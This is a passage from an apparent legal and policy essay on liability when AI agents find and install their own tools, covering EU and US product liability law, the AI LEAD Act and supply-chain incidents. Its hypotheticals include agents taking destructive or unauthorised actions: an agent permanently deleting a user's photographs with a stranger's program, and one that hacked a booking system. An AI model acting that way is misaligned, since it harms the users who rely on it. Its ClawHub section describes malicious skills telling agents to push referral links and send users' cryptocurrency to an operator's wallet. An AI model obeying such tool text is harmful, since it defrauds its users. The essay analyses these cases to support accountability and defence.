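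However, Srinivasan is probably too optimistic about existing technology. She thinks OpenTelemetry's standard fields for agents provide nearly all the infrastructure that liability law needs, and that the main thing missing is a legal mandate. Zhu and Pu's results suggest that a company could follow such a standard and still record almost nothing about where a failure began. OpenTelemetry allows companies to record more, so a mandate should specify what the log must contain as well as its format. It should also cover calls to ordinary tools, because the CV-ranking service might be a plain scoring program, and a rule about handoffs between agents would then miss the only connection that mattered.

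A useful log for the office example might look like this:

| Entry | Contents | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager's exact words and the time | Host company |
| Software | Versions of the model, the assistant and its standing instructions | Host company |
| Search | The search term, the results in order, and any paid placement | Host company and registry |
| Choice | The tool selected, the alternatives, and the reason the model gave | Host company |
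| Approval | No person approved the tool; the assistant connected it under the host company's default setting, which the firm never changed | Host company |
| Identity | The tool maker's verified name, the server's address and the tool's version | Registry and tool maker |
| Description | A full copy of the tool's description as the model read it that day | Host company |
| Call | The time, the inputs, and a list of the 140 applications sent | Host company |
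| Scoring | The version of the scoring method and the score for each applicant | Tool maker |
| Result | The ranked list as the tool returned it and as the manager saw it | Host company |
| Use | The five invitations to interview | Firm |

All the entries would need the same run number, so that an investigator could put the companies' records together. The approval entry has to name the setting and whoever chose it, because "approved automatically" would leave out the most important fact in the case. The log needs a copy of the tool's description, because the tool maker could later change the text that a link leads to. The model's stated reason is useful but does not prove why it chose the tool.

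Such a log is a risk to the applicants if it contains 140 complete applications. The host company could instead leave the applications with the firm and store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator could still use the fingerprints to confirm what the assistant sent.

With these records, the applicant ranked 130th could find out that a tool had scored the applications and who made the tool. The applicant could not tell from the log whether the scoring was fair, because that would require comparing scores across many applicants. The log would also be of little help to a private user whose only copy was on the same computer as the agent. In the home example, the tool deletes all but the newest of any files with the same name, and many programs call their log "log.txt", so the tool could delete the agent's log.

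### What the facts mean for the four answers

The evidence best supports the argument from design choice. A host company can't foresee every tool, but it can limit the search, save each approved description and check again when the text changes. It could also supply most of the entries in the log above, several of them on its own. This makes it hard for a host to argue that the risk was beyond its control. The evidence doesn't show that a host can detect every change on a tool maker's server, so it supports a duty to restrict, recheck and record more than a guarantee that every tool will work as expected. The same records would help the provider of a high-risk agent trace drift in its behaviour, which it must currently be able to do to comply with the AI Act.

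The case for holding the deployer responsible looks weaker, at least for tools the agent found by itself. At the end of 2025, a typical buyer could not learn from public sources how the maker had tested an agent, and some products barely showed what the agent was doing. But deployers control the goal, the permissions they knowingly grant and what they do with the result. The firm in the office example could have asked where the ranking came from before inviting anyone. If host companies published their tests and gave customers readable logs, it would be fair to expect more of deployers.

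The concentration on three families of models strengthens the case for requiring model developers to train their models to handle unfamiliar tools carefully. A duty on tool makers to add safety annotations also looks worthwhile, since more than half of tools lack them. The easiest improvements may be in the registries, because the changes Kraishan recommends would not require a registry to judge a tool's quality. Kraishan recommends that registries keep a history of tool definitions and that users have to consent again when a server moves to a different address.

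A finding that the tool maker was 30% responsible will rest largely on judgement, because the best systems miss the decisive step in about half of short logs and most long ones. Courts have long divided blame this way, so the cost can still be shared. But because tracing is so unreliable, the injured person should not have to prove whose part failed before receiving anything. The companies hold the records, so it is fairer to compensate the victim first and let the companies argue about the shares afterwards, or to use legal presumptions that make the victim's case easier to prove.

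## How product liability law treats a product made of many makers' parts

Product liability law already lets victims collect compensation before the companies settle who was at fault. Courts have applied it for decades to cars, factory machines and ships' engines built from many companies' parts. The injured person can usually claim from the maker of the finished product without proving carelessness. If that law also fits an agent that assembles itself, cases like the home example may need no new rules.

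The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, rewrites EU law with software in mind. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, so an agent released in November 2026 that deletes someone's photographs in March 2027 would normally come under the old rules. However, according to the new directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs), an update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, in which case the product counts as newly released on the day of the change.

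A directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states must pass theirs by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Several will probably miss the deadline. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a victim in a late country may have to rely on older national law, which the courts should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

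### Software, services and components

Software is a product under Article 4, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. According to the recitals, the provider of an AI system under the AI Act should count as a manufacturer. The host company in the home example is therefore the agent's manufacturer, and its liability doesn't depend on the agent's risk class under the AI Act.

A component is any item, physical or not, that forms part of a product or connects with it. The definition doesn't require the part to be there when the product goes on sale, so it easily covers the file-tidying program. The Directive does not cover services as such, but a digital service counts as a component if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system.

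Skills are harder to classify because they consist mostly of written instructions, and EU product liability law excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. But an agent that reads "delete anything older than a year" acts on it much as a computer runs a program, and the recitals treat software as a product partly because it can cause damage "through its execution". A court should probably treat such a skill as software, though its maker would have a decent argument that it is information.

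Under Article 8, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it took every care. It is also liable for damage from a defective component, provided the component was connected to the product within the manufacturer's control, and the component's own maker is then liable too. If an agent finds its own tools, its manufacturer's liability for a defective tool depends heavily on what "control" means.

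### Does letting an agent install any tool mean consenting to each one?

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes the connection itself or "authorises or consents to" a third party making it. The host company in the home example had never heard of the hobbyist's program, but it had built an agent that could install any program it found. No court has ruled on whether building such an agent counts as authorisation or consent, because the new rules cover only products released after 8 December 2026.

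The host company's best argument comes from recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. A company whose agent can install anything seems only to have made connections technically possible, though on a very large scale. If even recommending a brand isn't consent, saying nothing about a stranger's program doesn't seem to be either. The company could add that consent normally means agreeing to something in particular, and that without this limit it would be liable for the work of everyone who publishes a program.

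The owner can reply that recital 18 describes a manufacturer that makes it possible for somebody else to connect something to its product. In the home example, the host company's own product searched for the program, chose it, installed it and ran it. On this argument, the owner doesn't need to show consent, because the manufacturer made the connection itself, through software working as designed.

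The recitals also give the example of a smart television. If the manufacturer presents the television as including a video app, it remains liable for defects in the app, even though the buyer has to download it from another company's website. A host company that advertises an agent as able to "get whatever tools it needs" is arguably presenting those tools as part of its product. The comparison is limited, however, because the television's manufacturer had one known app in mind.

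The argument that the host company makes the connection itself is better. The company can object that the agent was running on the owner's computer, with the owner's permission, perhaps years after the sale, so the owner made the connection and merely used the agent to do it. But under the Directive a product stays within its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The host could have sent out an update the night before that made the agent ask first. A court that accepted this reasoning might draw the line as follows:

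| How the agent gets the tool | Does the host company have control? |
|---|---|
| The host presents the tool as part of the agent | Yes, even if the user has to download it |
| The agent finds and installs the tool without asking | Probably, because the host's software makes the connection |
| The agent suggests the tool, and the user approves it after a clear explanation | Probably not, because a recommendation is not consent |
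| The user types in the tool's address | Almost certainly not |

### A defect in the agent itself

The owner may not need to win the argument about control, because the agent itself may be defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its ability to acquire new features after release and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. According to the recitals, a company whose product can start behaving in ways nobody predicted is still liable for the harm this causes.

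A user who asks an agent for more disk space doesn't expect to permanently lose fifteen years of photographs. An agent that runs a stranger's program on a whole disk, without making a copy or asking first, is probably defective regardless of the program's quality. A court can find the defect in how the agent handles other people's products. This also addresses a weakness in the 2019 expert group's plan, which required the owner to show that at least one element triggered liability.

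Warnings would not help the host company much, because a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. Article 15 also prevents it from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person. Terms that make customers responsible for third-party tools therefore give host companies very little protection against a private person's claim under the Directive.

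The host company's control over the connection matters more when the agent has behaved sensibly. Suppose the hobbyist had described the program as moving duplicates to a folder from which they could be recovered, and the agent had tried it on a few files before using it on the rest. If the program then erased everything, it would be hard to call the agent defective. The owner would have to show that the host company controlled the connection, or sue someone else.

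### The hobbyist, the model developer and the registry

A claim against the hobbyist under the Directive would almost certainly fail. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and putting a program in an open repository is not commercial in itself. The exclusion no longer applies if the author charges for the program or collects personal data for anything beyond improving its security or compatibility. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's program into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for the program's defects. That is a good rule, but its drafters clearly had in mind a manufacturer that chooses its components, and applying it to a program the agent installed by itself raises the question of control again.

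The model is a simpler case, because the host company chose it and built the agent around it. The model developer is liable if the model was defective, for example because it regularly ran unfamiliar programs without checking what they would delete. Article 11 gives a component maker a defence if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The model developer would no doubt point to the host company's decision to let the agent run new programs with access to the whole disk.

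Registries would mostly not be liable. Article 8 can make an online platform liable if consumers can make contracts with traders there, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. Even then, the platform avoids liability if, within a month of the injured person's request, it names a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier. A hobbyist who gives a program away is probably not a trader. When an agent chooses the tools, the consumer may never see the registry, so it is hard to say what they would have believed about it.

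If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can normally sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither in the EU, the company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch is liable instead. This works for a toaster, because somebody has to bring it into the country. But an agent can download a program directly from a server abroad, with no warehousing and possibly no importer.

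Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product after its release, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes its manufacturer. A company that added its own deletion software to a general agent and sold the result to photographers might well qualify. The owner of the photographs would not, because supplying a product and putting it into service both require a commercial activity.

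Under the Directive, the original manufacturer remains liable after a modification within its control, and Article 11(2) stops it from arguing that the defect arose only after the sale. This is better for customers than the AI Act, under which the firm in the office example might become the provider because its assistant changed purpose.

### Proof and payment

The owner still has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but the host company holds most of the evidence. Once the owner shows that the claim is plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

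Under Article 10, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the unproven element is likely. According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. Since even the best models often fail to identify the step that caused a run to fail, this provision may determine the outcome of many cases about agents. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's general ban on stricter or looser national rules.

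If several companies are liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, as in the €100,000 example, and national law governs recourse among them. As a concession, small software firms can agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that it will not seek recourse from them. But a small firm whose tool an agent has found by itself has no contract with the host company that could include such a term.

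A third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce what the host company owes the owner, but the owner's negligence can. The company's argument seems weak if it blames the owner for giving the agent access to the whole disk, because the job was to free up space on that disk. The company could more fairly object that the owner kept no backup, though many private users keep none, and a host company can easily foresee this.

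### What the photographs are worth, and what the applicants lost

The European Union now requires compensation for the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes. The recitals give the example of files deleted from a hard drive. If the files are family photographs and a specialist recovers them for €900, the owner can claim the €900. If nobody can recover them, the owner has lost much more but may receive less, because family photographs have almost no market price. Compensation for non-material losses such as distress depends on national law, so owners in different countries could receive very different sums for the same kind of loss.

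The Directive also excludes data that people use professionally, even if they use it privately as well. A teacher who showed holiday photographs in geography lessons could therefore have trouble claiming for their loss. The Directive does cover physical property used for both home and work, such as a laptop. Companies can't claim at all, so a European business in PocketOS's position would need to rely on its contracts or on other liability rules for a deleted database.

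The 140 applicants in the office example have no claim under the Directive for the ranking itself, because they suffered none of the harms it covers, which are death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data. The recitals state that discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not by themselves trigger liability. An applicant who developed a medically recognised psychological illness would have a covered injury, but proving that one low ranking caused it would be very hard.

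The applicants would need to rely on other laws, which the Directive leaves in place. They could use equality law if the tool marked women down, and data protection law if the assistant sent their applications to an unknown company without a lawful basis. Their claims would mainly be against the firm and whoever decided how to process their data, so knowing who manufactured the assistant would not help them much.

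### American law on sound parts in unsafe machines

In 1996 McArthur Davis lost half a thumb and three fingers in a metal press at a Sharp microwave oven factory in Memphis. The press, made by Komatsu, had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the machine if anything crossed it. Another company, Orii, had drawn the production line's layout to Sharp's specifications. The layout put a robot in the path of the beam on the last press, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. A colleague restarted the line while Davis was reaching in to remove a piece of scrap.

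Davis settled with Orii and continued the case against Komatsu. A federal court asked the state's highest court which rule applied to a company that had supplied only a component. In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the judges adopted section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law. Under section 5, a commercial seller of a component is liable in two situations:

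- The component itself is defective and causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

California follows the same rule, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a standard jury instruction. The rule exists because a company supplying a sound part would otherwise have to hire experts to check machines it had no role in designing. A seller participates substantially if, for example, it designs a part specially for the finished product or has a large say in deciding which part is best. Building a part to the customer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough.

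A commercial tool maker whose tool works as described would therefore usually not be liable for what an agent does with it. The file-tidying program is less clearly sound, because two different bills can both be named "invoice.pdf", and permanently deleting one of them is poor design even in a downloads folder. That defect alone might make a company selling the program liable, but section 5 applies only to people in the business of supplying components, so it probably doesn't cover the hobbyist.

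The owner's lawyers could argue, more ambitiously, that the model developer is liable because its model chose the tidying program. A component seller can be liable if it plays a substantial role in choosing the right component. But the drafters had in mind a company's engineers advising a customer on a design, and nobody at the model developer advised anyone about this disk. To hold the developer liable, a court would have to extend the rule well beyond its intended use.

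The rule also presupposes that some other business is responsible for the finished product. Sharp had specified the press line and Orii had drawn it, but nobody drew a layout for the combination of agent and tidying program. If courts excused every company whose part was sound and treated nobody as the designer of the whole, the owner would bear the loss. This gives courts a good reason to treat the host company as the designer, since it built the software that joins the parts.

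### Warning about parts that others add

Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries served on US Navy ships with pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos to work properly. The manufacturers often delivered the equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Both men developed cancer and died. The makers of the asbestos parts had gone bankrupt, so the families, who could recover little from them, sued the equipment manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger.

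In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn about a part added by someone else if its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The majority rejected the manufacturers' argument that they were never responsible for parts other people added. It also rejected a duty to warn about every part that a customer might foreseeably add, because manufacturers would have to imagine countless combinations and users would get too many warnings. The decision applies only to maritime law, so state courts can decide cases on land differently.

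Under the *DeVries* rule, the host company would probably have no duty to warn about the hobbyist's program. The owner could argue that the agent requires tools just as the pumps required asbestos, since it can do little without them except produce text. But the pumps required a particular dangerous material, whereas an agent can use any of thousands of tools, most of them harmless. The company might still have a duty to warn that the agent installs strangers' programs and that some of them delete files. With that warning, the owner could have copied the photographs first, much as the sailors could have worn masks.

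The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the equipment manufacturer is often better placed to give the warning, because it knows what the finished product will be. When an agent assembles itself at runtime, nobody at the host company knows this in advance. But the company's software has each tool's name and description just before the agent installs it, which is early enough to warn the user about that tool.

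The EU has gone further than the American majority did. Article 7 requires courts to consider the foreseeable effect of other products, even if the agent doesn't need those products to work. But this is only one factor in deciding whether the agent is defective, so it doesn't oblige the host company to warn about every possible tool.

### Marketplaces

American courts disagree about when an online marketplace is strictly liable for a product that another company sells through it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that Amazon has faced strict liability "in some instances". In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding replacement laptop battery listed by another company. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the order in its own packaging. In 2021 the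 Texas Supreme Court ruled the other way after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had also stored and shipped that product, but it had never owned it, so it was not the seller under Texas law.

The California approach would distinguish sensibly between tool registries. Docker maintains the servers in its catalogue, so it is involved in the supply much as Amazon was, while the official MCP Registry is closer to a notice board. The Texas approach is less suitable for software, because users normally get a licence to run a program rather than ownership of it.

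### Whether software is a product in American courts

All these American rules assume that there is a product, and courts have traditionally taken that to mean a tangible thing. In the best-known case about AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company argued that its app was a service. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

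The court also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and provided computing infrastructure tailored to the company's needs. The court found that this, if true, could amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's models into the app. A model developer that only sells the same standard access to thousands of customers has a better defence than one that works closely with a host company.

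Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia* decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats it as confirmation that courts now apply product law to the design of AI systems, while Mondaq describes the chatbot's status as a product as an open question. The ruling calls the app a product, but the court was deciding only whether the case could continue, and it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. It later refused to allow an early appeal, the National Law Review reports. Google and Character.AI then agreed in principle to settle this and other cases, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains. No appeals court therefore ruled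 on whether the app was a product.

More decisions should follow, because a February order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists at least nine lawsuits against OpenAI. In another case in May, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope.

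The owner of the photographs would have an easier time with this issue than the families suing over chatbots, because deleting a file is something the software does, not an idea or an opinion. The Florida court also cited an earlier state ruling that treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim, that the app had distracted a driver, was about how it worked. A ranked list of job applicants is closer to expression, so a host company might argue that it is only information.

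### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products. Senator Dick Durbin introduced the bill with Senator Josh Hawley on 29 September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page shows it in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It was not law by August 2026, when the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted among the selected federal AI bills it tracks. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

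The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system. A substantial modification is a deliberate change by the deployer that alters the system's purpose, function or manner of use, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A tool installation that an agent carries out by itself would rarely qualify, because the deployer made no deliberate change and a host company that designed its agent to install tools can hardly say that it didn't anticipate this. The bill would leave most of the responsibility for runtime assembly with the host company.

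The bill would also help the rejected applicants more than the EU's Directive does, because it covers financial and reputational harm. They would still need to prove that a defect or a lack of care caused their loss. But the bill is harsher on private people, because it counts those who use an AI system for personal purposes as deployers. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. Someone whose agent hacked a fitness studio's booking system could then owe the studio compensation for a defect in the agent because the host company had gone bankrupt.

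The bill might also make volunteers liable. Few people would call the hobbyist's program AI, but the bill's definition covers software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)" to affect actions or decisions. Read literally, that might include a program that decides which files to delete. The bill's liability provisions make no exception for free software, so Congress would do well to add one like the EU's.

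### Parts that nobody chose

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. He notes that courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. He also distinguishes a driver who chooses an autonomous car from a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in their care. The owner of the photographs is more like the driver, and the applicants are more like the patient.

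Herbosch seems largely right about the home example. A company sold the agent under its own name, the agent destroyed something belonging to its user, and the user had no practical way to inspect the agent. The same would be true of a faulty washing machine. Courts can also hold the host company liable for careless design without deciding whether it consented to a particular program.

The comparison is weaker when a tool runs on its maker's server. In the EU, software is a product even if people reach it through the cloud, so a remote program that scores CVs probably qualifies. A tool is more likely to be a service if its maker's staff read the CVs themselves, or if it only supplies information such as a weather forecast. A service would count as a component only if the agent couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and an agent that can choose among ten weather services doesn't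 need any particular one. In the United States, a court that treated the remote tool as a service would usually ask whether its maker had been careless.

Physical parts also change little after they leave the factory. An expert could examine Komatsu's press after the accident and be fairly confident that it was still as Komatsu had delivered it. The maker of a remote tool can change it every week. American strict liability usually depends on a product's condition when it was sold, and strict liability under the AI LEAD Act would too. The most sensible approach would be to treat each call as a new supply of the tool's current version. The injured person would then need to know which version the agent called, and the tool maker may no longer have a copy of it.

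## What software supply chains show about responsibility for components

Developers have built software from components written by strangers for decades, and that software keeps changing after release. Durieux (2025) cites an estimate that 90% of modern applications contain open-source components. The companies that use these components have already had to work out who checks them, who repairs them and who bears the losses when they fail.

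### How one package brings in hundreds

A developer who wants a program to read dates in many formats seldom writes that code, because it is easier to list an existing package that does it. A package manager then downloads that package from a registry, along with its dependencies, which are the packages it needs, the packages those need, and so on. A developer who picks five packages can easily end up with several hundred, most of them written by people the developer has never heard of. The list may also allow newer versions, so building the same program next month can bring in different code.

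This is already quite close to an agent that finds its own tools. The main difference is that a software company normally puts its program together before release and can at least test the result, whereas an agent may connect a tool in the middle of a job and use it a second later.

### Log4j and the missing customer list

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it with support from the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature proposed by someone in the wider community. Eight years later, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported that attackers could use the feature to take control of a machine, and somebody made the flaw public before a fix was ready.

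The volunteers who maintained Log4j could fix it, but they couldn't install the fix in other people's products and didn't know who their users were. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry, the lack of a customer list slowed the response. Companies had to search their own systems and wait for their suppliers to do the same. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about a year's work for sixteen people.

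The Board concluded that a suitable expert could have spotted the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no resources for such a review. Plenty of companies were selling products that contained Log4j and could have paid for one. Each of them could also leave it to the others. (Attackers used the flaw less than many experts had predicted, though the Board warns that many organisations kept no figures.)

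US regulators put pressure on the companies that used the component. The FTC (2022) threatened legal action against any company that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers from the flaw, and reminded them of the credit agency Equifax. Equifax had left a known flaw unrepaired, which exposed the personal information of 147 million people, and it agreed to pay $700 million to settle with federal and state authorities. The Equifax flaw was in Apache Struts, another open-source component, as the security company Sophos points out. Equifax paid because it had not installed a repair, even though others had written the faulty code. The Board heard anecdotal reports that the FTC's warning prompted a good deal of repair work.

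This approach works only once someone has found the flaw. A host company can reasonably be held responsible for a tool that it keeps connecting after public warnings, but the same reasoning is harder to apply to a tool that nobody has complained about yet.

### A maintainer who turned out to be an attacker

Lasse Collin, who maintained the widely used compression tool xz, called it "an unpaid hobby project". In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the work. One of them did so shortly after Collin had mentioned long-term mental health problems. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would have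 let the attacker run commands on many Linux machines without logging in.

On 28 March, 33 days after the release, the developer Andres Freund privately warned Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, that he had found the backdoor. Debian went back to an older version of the software the same day. By then the backdoor had reached Debian's testing edition and a beta of Fedora, another version of Linux.

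If the attack had succeeded, its victims could not have recovered much compensation from anyone. "Jia Tan" is probably a false name, and Collin was himself a victim of the scheme. Jack Cable and Aeva Black of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued afterwards that the burden of security shouldn't fall on one maintainer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they wanted companies that use open-source software to contribute money or developers' time. The problem evidently remained unsolved in May 2026, when, amid a wave of malware attacks, CISA's acting director was still "particularly worried about" the open-source community, according to CyberScoop's *CISA chief frets about open-source vulnerabilities, delayed security improvements*.

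### One added line in an email tool

Postmark, an email service, publishes a tool server (an MCP server) that lets agents send messages. In September 2025 a developer copied it and uploaded the copy to npm, a large registry of software packages, under the name "postmark-mcp". Version 1.0.16 contained one extra line, which sent the developer a hidden copy of every email. The security company Koi found the line and called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

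Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. This is a guess, since one organisation can download a package many times. Koi also sells protection against this kind of attack. It describes a tool that had earned its users' trust over months, but The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. It also reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total.

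When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new downloads, but agents already using the package would keep sending out copies of emails until somebody removed it. Koi mentions no lawsuit or prosecution.

The developer apparently used a real name and maintained 31 other packages. Verified identities would help an injured person find someone to sue, but they don't stop everybody. Checking the link to Postmark, for example with the official MCP Registry's test of internet domains, would have been more useful in this case.

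Attackers have also used the protocol's name. OSV's *MAL-2026-11472* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, covers an npm package from July called "mcp-server-boilerplate", which Amazon's scanner reported. The package had nothing to do with MCP and collected identifying information about whoever installed it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, has had a much larger problem. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender reported in February 2026 that about 17% of the skills it had analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious, and Koi counted 341 malicious skills. A few publishers can account for much of such a total, since VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, analysed 314 skills from a single user who consistently used them to deliver malware.

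ClawHub responded by removing or flagging the skills from these early campaigns and by scanning skills automatically with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for financial traders and delivered programs that steal data from Macs. A third contained similar malware in a file so large that some scanners would skip it. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

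The other two skills attacked through the agent's ordinary work. One, called "money-radar", offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time an agent used it, the skill fetched a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's website and told the agent to always use the list's links, which tracked referrals for the publisher's profit. The last skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, as part of a scheme to profit from the launch of a new token.

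After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42's account gives no number of victims and mentions no fine, arrest or compensation. In practice the penalty was a ban, which matters little to somebody who can open another account. Removal has limits too. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that skills deleted from ClawHub stayed in its public copy on GitHub, which many people were cloning for their own use.

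### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of manufacturers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software, requires the manufacturer of a finished product to exercise due diligence so that third-party components don't compromise the product's security (Article 13(5)). The duty covers free components that volunteers publish. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer might check a component's history of security updates, look it up in databases of known flaws or run its own tests.

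A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer, deal with the flaw, and share any fix it has written. The law therefore requires part of what Cable and Black asked for. The manufacturer must also keep handling flaws in both its own code and components for a support period, normally at least five years.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), but manufacturers have had to report certain problems since 11 September 2026. Under Article 14, a host company that learns attackers are using a flaw in its agent has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance from the Irish cybersecurity authority, adds that the final manufacturer has to report a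 flaw even in somebody else's component, once it confirms that its own product is affected. The reporting duty also covers older products that are still on the market.

The Act requires much less of volunteers. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for, and it doesn't treat publishing free software as a commercial activity if the publisher earns no money from it. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, such as certain foundations, are "stewards" with lighter duties. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, an unofficial copy of the provision, begins with the duty to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy. Stewards will eventually have to report through the same online system as manufacturers, ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, but that duty does not apply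 yet. Only an organisation can be a steward, so someone in Collin's position would have no duties.

Hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it on the market. A registry becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. Docker's catalogue would come closer to meeting that condition than a registry where anyone can publish.

### How far the Act reaches an agent's tools

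These rules work quite well for an agent with a fixed list of tools, because a host company that ships an agent with twelve tool servers knows which twelve to check. But the Act's recitals describe due diligence over components that a manufacturer integrates "during the design and development phase". In the home example, the file-tidying program was added long after that phase, and nobody at the host company integrated it in the usual sense.

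A regulator could instead rely on the general risk assessment in Article 13. The assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable use, and the manufacturer must update it as appropriate during the support period. After what happened on ClawHub, a company whose agent installs programs from an open registry can hardly say that it didn't foresee malicious ones. The company might therefore have to limit what new tools can do, even if it has no duty to examine each one.

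Remote tools fit less well. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the Act covers remote components that the product can't work without. The office assistant can still draft and schedule without the CV-ranking service, so that service probably isn't part of the product.

The reporting duty suits runtime assembly better. An incident counts as severe if it leads to malicious code running in the product or on the user's systems, and under this part of the definition it doesn't matter who chose the code. If a commercial agent installed a skill that stole passwords, its manufacturer would probably have to report the incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The manufacturer would also have to tell affected users and, where necessary, explain what they could do. Such a notice would have helped people who still had the copied email tool after its developer deleted it from npm.

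Host companies will have to work some of this out without detailed standards. Standards bodies are writing seventeen sets of rules for particular kinds of product, but as Nannini and colleagues note, none covers AI products, so a company that builds agents has to assess itself against general standards written for conventional software. This has some benefit, because a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and has the documentation to show it, also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

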